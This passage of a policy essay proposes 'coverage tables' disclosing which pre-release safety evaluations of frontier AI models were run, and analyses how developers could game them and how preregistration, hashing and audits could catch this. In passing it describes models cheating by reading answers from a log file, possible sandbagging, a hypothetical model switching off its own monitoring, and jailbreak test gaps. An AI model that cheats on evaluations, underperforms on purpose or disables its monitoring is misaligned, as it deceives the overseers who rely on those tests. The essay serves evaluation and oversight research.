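But a row contains very little of this. OpenAI's report on Astra already names its biological tests and gives the number of questions, the scores and the thresholds. An attacker would learn less from "Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions, dropped" than from that report. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on biological evaluations that takes a similar view of what is dangerous to share. Its members will discuss what such tests measure, but will not request or exchange benchmark content, evaluation data or non-public system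 configurations.

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an older forum post advising AI companies, suggests publishing evaluation questions and methods unless that would be dangerous. If it would be, the post suggests publishing a small subset and offering more to other developers, government and auditors. A coverage table could follow the same rule.

The objection is stronger for gaps in safeguards. Suppose a row on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) reads "Resistance to jailbreaks in Swahili: dropped, out of time". Attackers would then know where to start. They could find any weakness themselves by trying several languages, but the row would save them the effort in the first days after release, when the developer is least prepared. Here it seems right to publish a vaguer row, such as "one of nine jailbreak tests dropped", and give the full version to officials.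 The developer should have to name the test once it has run it and fixed any problems it found.

### What lawyers and reporters would do with it

A table entry that reads "Dropped: out of time" would look terrible for the developer in court. If Heron 2 later switched off its monitoring at a hospital and a patient died, the family could use the entry to show that the developer had thought of exactly this danger, planned a test for it, and released the model without running it. That may be worse for the developer than never having thought of the test, because it shows that the developer knew about the risk.

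Keeping the table private would not remove the problem, because the other side in an American lawsuit can generally demand internal documents, including the test plan and whatever staff wrote to each other when the software broke. Publishing the table would let journalists and potential plaintiffs find the gap for free before anyone sues.

The table could also help the developer's legal defence. A reason the developer wrote down at the time, with a date and a plan for finishing the test, is much more convincing than one its lawyers produce three years later. Whether that outweighs the harm of admitting that the test was unfinished would depend on the reason, and developers with weak reasons would be worse off. That is probably good for everybody else, but it means legal departments are likely to oppose the format more strongly than engineers do.

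A developer's lawyers might also water down the table. None of the nine admissions in Anthropic's September report gives lack of time as the reason. Lack of time may not have been the reason for any of them, but it is the reason a lawyer would most want to delete. A legislature could reduce this temptation by establishing that a disclosed gap is not by itself proof of negligence. American federal courts already bar plaintiffs from proving negligence by pointing to repairs a company made after an accident, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs.

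Bad publicity is a smaller problem, since developers also get it when they stay silent. Fortune wrote about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because its model card was missing.

### Models that nobody has announced

A coverage table could reveal products that a developer wants to keep secret. If the developer argues that a new model is safe because it is weaker than an unreleased one, the table has to mention the unreleased one. A long list of planned tests for one ability may also show competitors what the company is working on.

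Publishing the table with the model solves part of this problem, because the model is no longer secret by then. The table could refer to an unreleased comparison model as "an internal model tested in June", without giving its name or scores. Readers would then know that they can't examine that model, and could give the comparison less weight.

Some dangers arise before release, while a model is in use only inside the company, and a public table would come too late for those. Evaluators who work inside the company could see a fuller table. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomes calls by frontier companies to bring in outside evaluators on these terms and says that all such companies should do so. The signatories say that evaluators should keep full editorial control, that no frontier company should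 own them or tie their pay to their findings, and that they should be open about their methods, findings and access. An evaluator who had to keep the whole table secret would not meet that last condition, so the developer would need to agree beforehand which parts the evaluator can describe.

### Delay

A team that is two weeks from a release and already behind won't welcome another document, but it can fill in most of the table earlier. Staff would write the six planning columns before testing starts and could fill in others as each test ends.

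The remaining work comes from late changes. SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra eleven days before the model's release, and any row about those tests would have needed revising. If ten rows change in the last week, redrafting them takes a little over three hours, and the two reviews take about as long. That is less than one person's working day, but it could still delay a release if the only lawyer who knows the subject is busy. In that case, a developer could publish the table with the contested reasons marked "under review" and fill them in within a fixed period, such as two weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI already print dated corrections in their reports.

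A rule that developers must finish every planned test would cause far more delay than requiring a coverage table. With a coverage table, Heron 2's developer can release on the planned date with three of the table's four rows incomplete, as long as it discloses this. The release would be delayed only if someone senior read the table and decided that the gaps were too serious, and in that case the delay would be worthwhile.

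### Small developers

The time needed to write the table grows with the number of tests, which helps small companies. A company that plans ten tests would need a little over three hours to draft it. Legal review could cost more than the drafting, because a ten-person company probably has no lawyer on staff. Five hours of outside advice at $600 an hour would cost $3,000.

Small developers are at a disadvantage mainly in paying for the tests. Hugging Face says that university groups, government AI institutes and journalists now run out of money before technical ability when they try to test frontier agents, and that a laboratory able to fine-tune a small model can no longer assume it can afford the benchmarks the field takes seriously. For a small company, $9,500 for PaperBench may be an employee's monthly salary.

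Sharing results would lower the cost. Hugging Face says that a developer, a university group and an auditor may each pay for nearly the same run because each publishes a single score without the underlying records. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all techniques for shortening tests combined. A small developer whose model is well behind the frontier could often mark its advanced tests as dropped, citing a comparison with a stronger model's results as the reason.

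This doesn't work as well if the small developer started from somebody else's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and trained it further. The original developer's scores are then a reasonable guide to the model's knowledge, but further training can change how readily it refuses dangerous requests. Refusal tests on a few hundred prompts are cheap, so those are the ones to rerun.

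California's law already places fewer requirements on developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. A rule on coverage tables could use a similar cut-off, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A ten-person company that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model on virology papers could release something riskier than a much richer company's customer-service bot. An exemption should therefore also depend on what the model can do.

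## How could a coverage table mislead, and who could check it?

A developer that wants to look thorough can make a coverage table misleading without inventing any scores, because it also writes the plan that readers compare the results with. At least five tricks would work on Heron 2's table. The accurate version has four rows: the exam questions (run), the hacking exercises (partly run), the novice trial (run on an earlier model) and the monitoring exercises (dropped).

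### Writing the plan after the results

Heron 2's developer finished 25 of its 40 planned hacking exercises. If nobody outside the company has a copy of the plan, staff can change "40" to "25" before they publish the table.

| Hacking exercises | Planned amount | Amount done | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 40 exercises, 10 attempts each | 25 exercises, 10 attempts each | Partly run |
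| Edited plan | 25 exercises, 10 attempts each | 25 exercises, 10 attempts each | Run |

The developer could edit the decisive result in the same way. Suppose it had planned to delay the release if Heron 2 solved any of the five hardest exercises, and Heron 2 then solved one. Changing "any" to "any two" would let the release go ahead.

A dated copy of the plan, held by someone outside the company, would expose both edits. The date must be earlier than the first attempt in the test logs, since a developer could otherwise run everything and then file a "plan" that fits what it did. Carro, Burnell and colleagues call this covert "post-registration" in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations. They think public registration discourages it, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, which is awkward for a developer that has already finished testing.

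### Planning fewer tests

A developer can avoid gaps in its coverage table by planning less. In this example, Heron 2's developer decides before testing to leave out the novice trial and the monitoring exercises, and to plan only 25 hacking exercises.

| Planned evaluation | Status |
|---|---|
| 300 exam questions on handling viruses | Run |
| 25 hacking exercises | Run |

Leaving a row out of the plan is probably the hardest trick to catch, because the plan and its date are both genuine. A checker has to use other sources to work out which rows should be there. The table for Heron 1 would list the novice trial, so its absence from a later table would stand out. If the developer's safety framework lists loss of control as a danger, the table should have a row for it even without a test. Neither check works for a danger that the developer has discussed only internally.

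*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting auditors define their own metrics and criteria, so that they do more than validate the approaches a company has chosen. Such an auditor could ask why nobody had tested whether Heron 2 tampers with its monitoring. Carro and colleagues want evaluators to survey the available methods and justify their choice in writing, which would also leave some record of the tests they considered and rejected. They complain that recent reports from the largest developers include very little about why the company chose its benchmarks, or whether it ran others and left them out.

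### Splitting an easy test into many rows

The exam questions cost little to run, and Heron 2's developer finished all 300. The developer could list them as six tests of 50 questions, one for each family of viruses.

| How the developer lists the exam questions | Rows marked "run" | All rows | Share run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Six tests | 6 | 9 | 67% |

Thirty tests of ten questions would bring the share to 91%, still with no extra testing.

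A fixed rule about what counts as one test would make this harder. *Evaluation Cards* sorts every score into five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite of several benchmarks, a single benchmark, a split (such as the algebra questions within a mathematics benchmark) and the scoring rule. If coverage tables allowed only one row per benchmark for each claim, the six sets of questions would share a row because they are splits. The developer could still present the six sets as separate benchmarks under different names, but a reader could spot this because all six would have the same entry in the claim column.

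### Marking a weak run as complete

Suppose the plan for the hacking exercises sets the number of attempts but not the time allowed for each. In this example, which uses made-up scores, the developer finishes all 400 attempts whatever the time limit.

| Time allowed per attempt | Attempts planned and done | Exercises solved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 400 | 5% of attempts | Run |
| 8 hours | 400 | 35% of attempts | Run |

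Anyone who saw only the first row would think Heron 2 was bad at hacking. This is why the planned-amount column covers hours and tools as well as attempts. But a developer could still plan a weak test of only ten minutes and report it accurately in the table.

An outsider could catch this by properly repeating a small part of the test. If 5% is really the best Heron 2 can do, 20 new attempts should produce about one success, with only about a 2% chance of four or more. If its true rate is 35%, the chance of at least four is 96%. So 20 attempts, a twentieth of the original test, would usually be enough if the outsider picks the exercises at random and runs the model well.

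Reading transcripts is another check. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and also found many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Because a checklist relies on the company's word, it catches honest mistakes much better than deception. But a company may be more reluctant to give an evaluator a false answer than to leave something out of a report.

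### Giving every row the same reason

| Planned evaluation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novice trial | Dropped | Exam scores made it unnecessary |
| Monitoring exercises | Dropped | Exam scores made it unnecessary |

This reason is weak but relevant for the novice trial, since knowledge of viruses is part of what a novice would need. It makes no sense for the monitoring exercises, because exam scores on handling viruses can't show whether Heron 2 would switch off its own monitoring. The mismatch becomes obvious if the developer has to name both the result and the rule that made it decisive, as in the closed list of reasons described earlier.

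Dates help here too, because the developer must have had the exam scores before it dropped the test. Readers can also check the next model's table. If Heron 2's developer promised to run the missing tests within a month, the table for Heron 3 should include the results. If the same test is marked "out of time" for three models in a row, readers can reasonably conclude that the developer never meant to run it.

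### PREP-Eval, step by step

Most of these checks need a plan from before the tests. Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases, and evaluators complete three of them before they collect any data. Applied to Heron 2's hacking exercises, the protocol would work like this:

1. **Goals.** The evaluators write down why they are testing, what would count as success, how certain the answer needs to be, what resources they have and what might go wrong. A practice network that could fail belongs here.
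2. **Design.** They compare possible methods, choose one, justify it, and specify how they will analyse the results. For the hacking exercises, this includes whether an exercise counts as solved after one success in ten attempts.
3. **Plan.** They set out the stages, timeline and expected outputs, ask colleagues for comments, and then file the whole document in a repository that stamps it with the date.
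4. **Data collection.** They try out the set-up on a few samples. If they find a problem, they adjust the protocol and document each change. Then they run the full test and check that it followed the sampling plan.
5. **Analysis.** They look for unexpected patterns, carry out the planned analysis, measure the uncertainty and inspect odd results. They can revise the analysis plan at this stage too.
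6. **Review.** They draw conclusions, record what went badly and decide what to do next. The final report documents and explains every departure from the filed plan, and they file it beside the plan so that others can compare the two.

The two filings, at the end of phases 3 and 6, are the minimum. Evaluators who expect many changes can keep the document in a version-control system such as GitHub, which records each edit.

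For Heron 2, the filed plan would specify 40 exercises, and the final report would have to explain why only 25 have results. That covers the "partly run" row well. But the protocol applies to one evaluation project at a time, so a developer could follow it for the hacking exercises and never start a project for the monitoring test. The coverage table would have to index the plans.

Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on six cases, including a red-teaming exercise on GPT-3. Five are existing studies that they rewrote in the new format, sometimes with little information, and the sixth is hypothetical. These cases are decent evidence that the format can describe many kinds of evaluation, but they don't show that a team two weeks from a release would stick to it.

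### Keeping a plan private but fixed

Some developers will want to keep their plans secret until release. Carro and colleagues allow private registration, for example with a trusted third party. A developer that doesn't want to show anyone the plan yet can instead publish a cryptographic hash of it.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches a given string. Heron 2's developer would publish the string before testing, in a place that records the date. After the release, it would share the plan, and anyone could run it through the same function and compare the strings. If staff had changed "40" to "25" in the plan after that date, the strings would not match.

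The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because plans are fairly predictable. If a competitor could narrow the plan down to a million possible versions, an ordinary laptop could hash them all within seconds and find the match. With a 128-bit random number in the file, the competitor would also have to guess that number, out of about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

The developer can also hash each row separately, with its own random number. It could later reveal 37 of 40 rows to the public and the other three only to an auditor, who could confirm that those three had not changed either.

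A hash doesn't stop a developer from preparing several plans. A developer unsure whether three of its tests will go well can write eight plans, one for each combination of including or leaving out those tests, and publish a hash of each. It can then reveal only the plan that leaves out the tests that went badly. To prevent this, a registry would have to allow only one entry per model, number any later versions, and require the developer to reveal every version in the end. The developer could also have run some tests in secret before publishing the hash, so an auditor would still have to check the logs.

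### How often do evaluators file a plan?

Filed plans appear to be very rare. The *Evaluation Cards* website covers 635 benchmarks but doesn't link to a preregistration for any of them.

People may still write plans. The site collects its information automatically, so it would miss a plan kept in a private file or not mentioned in a paper. The field also describes a benchmark, while a developer's plan would be about testing a particular model on that benchmark.

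Some evaluators do preregister. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its work while keeping the quality high. *Evaluation Cards* preregistered its own literature review, which started with 748 papers and ended with 52. So the empty column is strong evidence that readers can't find plans where they would look, but weaker evidence about how many plans exist. The difference hardly matters to someone checking a coverage table, who can't use a plan they can't find.

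### When testers change their minds

Good testers change course when they find something, which could make them look worse when their work is compared with a fixed plan. Suppose the staff testing Heron 2 notice during the twelfth of 40 hacking exercises that the model has been reading the answers from a log file on the practice network. They stop, repair the network, start again and design a new test of whether the model tampers with logs. They then run out of time after finishing 25 exercises. A rival's staff overlook the same behaviour and complete all 40. Their table lists the exercises as "run", while the more careful team's lists them as "partly run" and includes a test that was never in the plan.

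After GPT-6 Astra succeeded in an easier first attack, OpenAI usefully improvised by having it attack the official version of a browser. A developer that expected criticism for every departure from its plan might have stopped at the first result.

Carro and colleagues reply that preregistration doesn't restrict what evaluators do, and only makes clear which decisions they took in advance and which they took along the way. They consider any deviation acceptable if the evaluators can explain it clearly. Researchers in medicine work under a similar rule, and many of them change their outcomes without disclosing it, so the log needs enough detail for an outsider to check it. For Heron 2, it might look like this:

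| Change | What staff had seen by then | Reason | Score under the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the network and restarted the exercises | Results from 12 exercises | The model was reading answers from a log file | 9 of 12 solved |
| Added a test of log tampering | The same 12 exercises | The model's behaviour in those exercises | None, as the test is new |

The last column matters most. Restarting the exercises will probably lower Heron 2's score, which suits the developer, so a suspicious reader would want to see the original score of 9 out of 12. The added test can only make the developer look worse, so it needs much less justification.

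A log resolves most of the objection, but readers who only count rows would still prefer the careless rival. To correct for this, the table could mark new tests as "added during testing" and leave them out of any count of planned tests.

Timing is a bigger problem. Carro and colleagues say their protocol doesn't suit very short projects or purely exploratory work, and that routine tests with settled methods don't need it. They think human uplift studies may need a different protocol. Yet they consider it most valuable for audits and high-stakes decisions, and testing before a release is often both high-stakes and rushed. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, for example. In such cases a one-page plan is probably the best anyone can expect. For red teaming, the plan could fix the number of people, the hours, the targets and the rule for stopping, and leave the testers free to choose their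 prompts.

### Attesting to rows that outsiders can't see

Even with a logged plan, readers can't check the rows that the developer withholds. The simplest check is for an independent party to read those rows and publish a sentence about what it found. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar sentence. It states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything else important to the report's conclusions. For a coverage table, the independent party might write, "The developer withheld three rows. We have read them, and one of them makes us less confident about the cyber result."

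This becomes harder when most of the evidence is hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is close to an attested list of withheld rows.

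Readers of that table learn what kind of evidence exists, but they have to trust METR about what it means. This takes a lot of trust, because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are significantly uncertain. An attestation is much more reliable for a simple fact, such as whether a test produced a score.

### Four levels of assurance

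Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an outside check deserves. Auditors at higher levels rely less on what the company tells them and look at the whole company, while those at lower levels can mainly draw conclusions about one system. The last column of the table applies the idea to Heron 2.

| Level | Brundage and colleagues' description | A possible check on Heron 2's table |
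|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and a baseline for all frontier AI | The auditor compares the table with the plan and results that the developer supplies |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | The auditor also searches the test logs and interviews staff about tests that never reached the plan |
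| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; at the top level, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | The auditor can rule out secret test runs |

An AAL-1 check would catch a wrong status or a mismatch in the amounts. It would probably miss a plan that staff rewrote after the results came in, unless someone outside had a dated copy or a hash of the original. An AAL-2 check has a fair chance of finding the rewrite in the logs.

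Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They want each conclusion to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. An attestation for a coverage table should therefore name the checkpoint and the safeguards. The GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio tested shared a checkpoint but differed sharply in their refusals, so an attestation that was accurate for one could have been wrong for another.

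Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that test models. They know the practical obstacles well, but they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

### What METR found in Anthropic's unpublished evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed two parts of it, and both reviews show what a reader with access can notice that the public can't.

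Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do great harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

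The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if everything in the report was true. A coverage table could mislead in the same way if it marked a monitoring test "run" and linked to accurate results while the company kept the most worrying examples internal.

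The terms of this review were also weak, because Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. But if companies can veto reviews, the public sees only those they allow, which is another form of selective reporting. A review published under such terms is fairly convincing when it criticises the company, as this one does, and less so when it is favourable.

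METR had more access for its second review, published on November 5. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but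 it left out how close that guess was to two. The results column of a coverage table should therefore give the number and its uncertainty, not only which side of a threshold it fell on.

METR's earlier reviews suggest that outside reviewers are willing to disagree with a company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and promised to update its review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. A coverage table could make such a promise easier to check if the reviewer published a hash of the full table it had read. Anyone who later received the full table could then confirm that it was the same one.

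### Who checks the checkers?

Brundage and colleagues think that publishing more cannot solve the problem by itself, because many details are properly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the greatest need is for far more concrete evidence in public. She considers talk of verifying and auditing premature because AI companies don't yet make claims about losing control of AI that are precise enough to check. Public evidence would also help outsiders judge whether an evaluator investigated well or was simply friendly to the company, which they can't tell from a verdict alone.

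A coverage table partly meets both demands. "We ran 25 of 40 exercises on this checkpoint" is precise enough for an auditor to verify, and the public can read it. The table wouldn't show whether the exercises measure the danger, and on that larger question Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence looks stronger.

Evaluators also need some independence from the companies. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it free access to their models, which they could presumably withdraw. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

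Few people are available to do this work. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, only two of them from 2026, so an organisation of its kind could not check every row of every developer's table. It could check a random sample instead. If a developer misstated four rows out of 40, an auditor who checked five at random would find at least one of them 43% of the time, and checking ten would raise that to 70%. If the developer misstated only the single row that mattered, ten random checks would find it only a quarter of the time. An auditor should therefore check every row that could have changed the release decision, and choose the rest at random.
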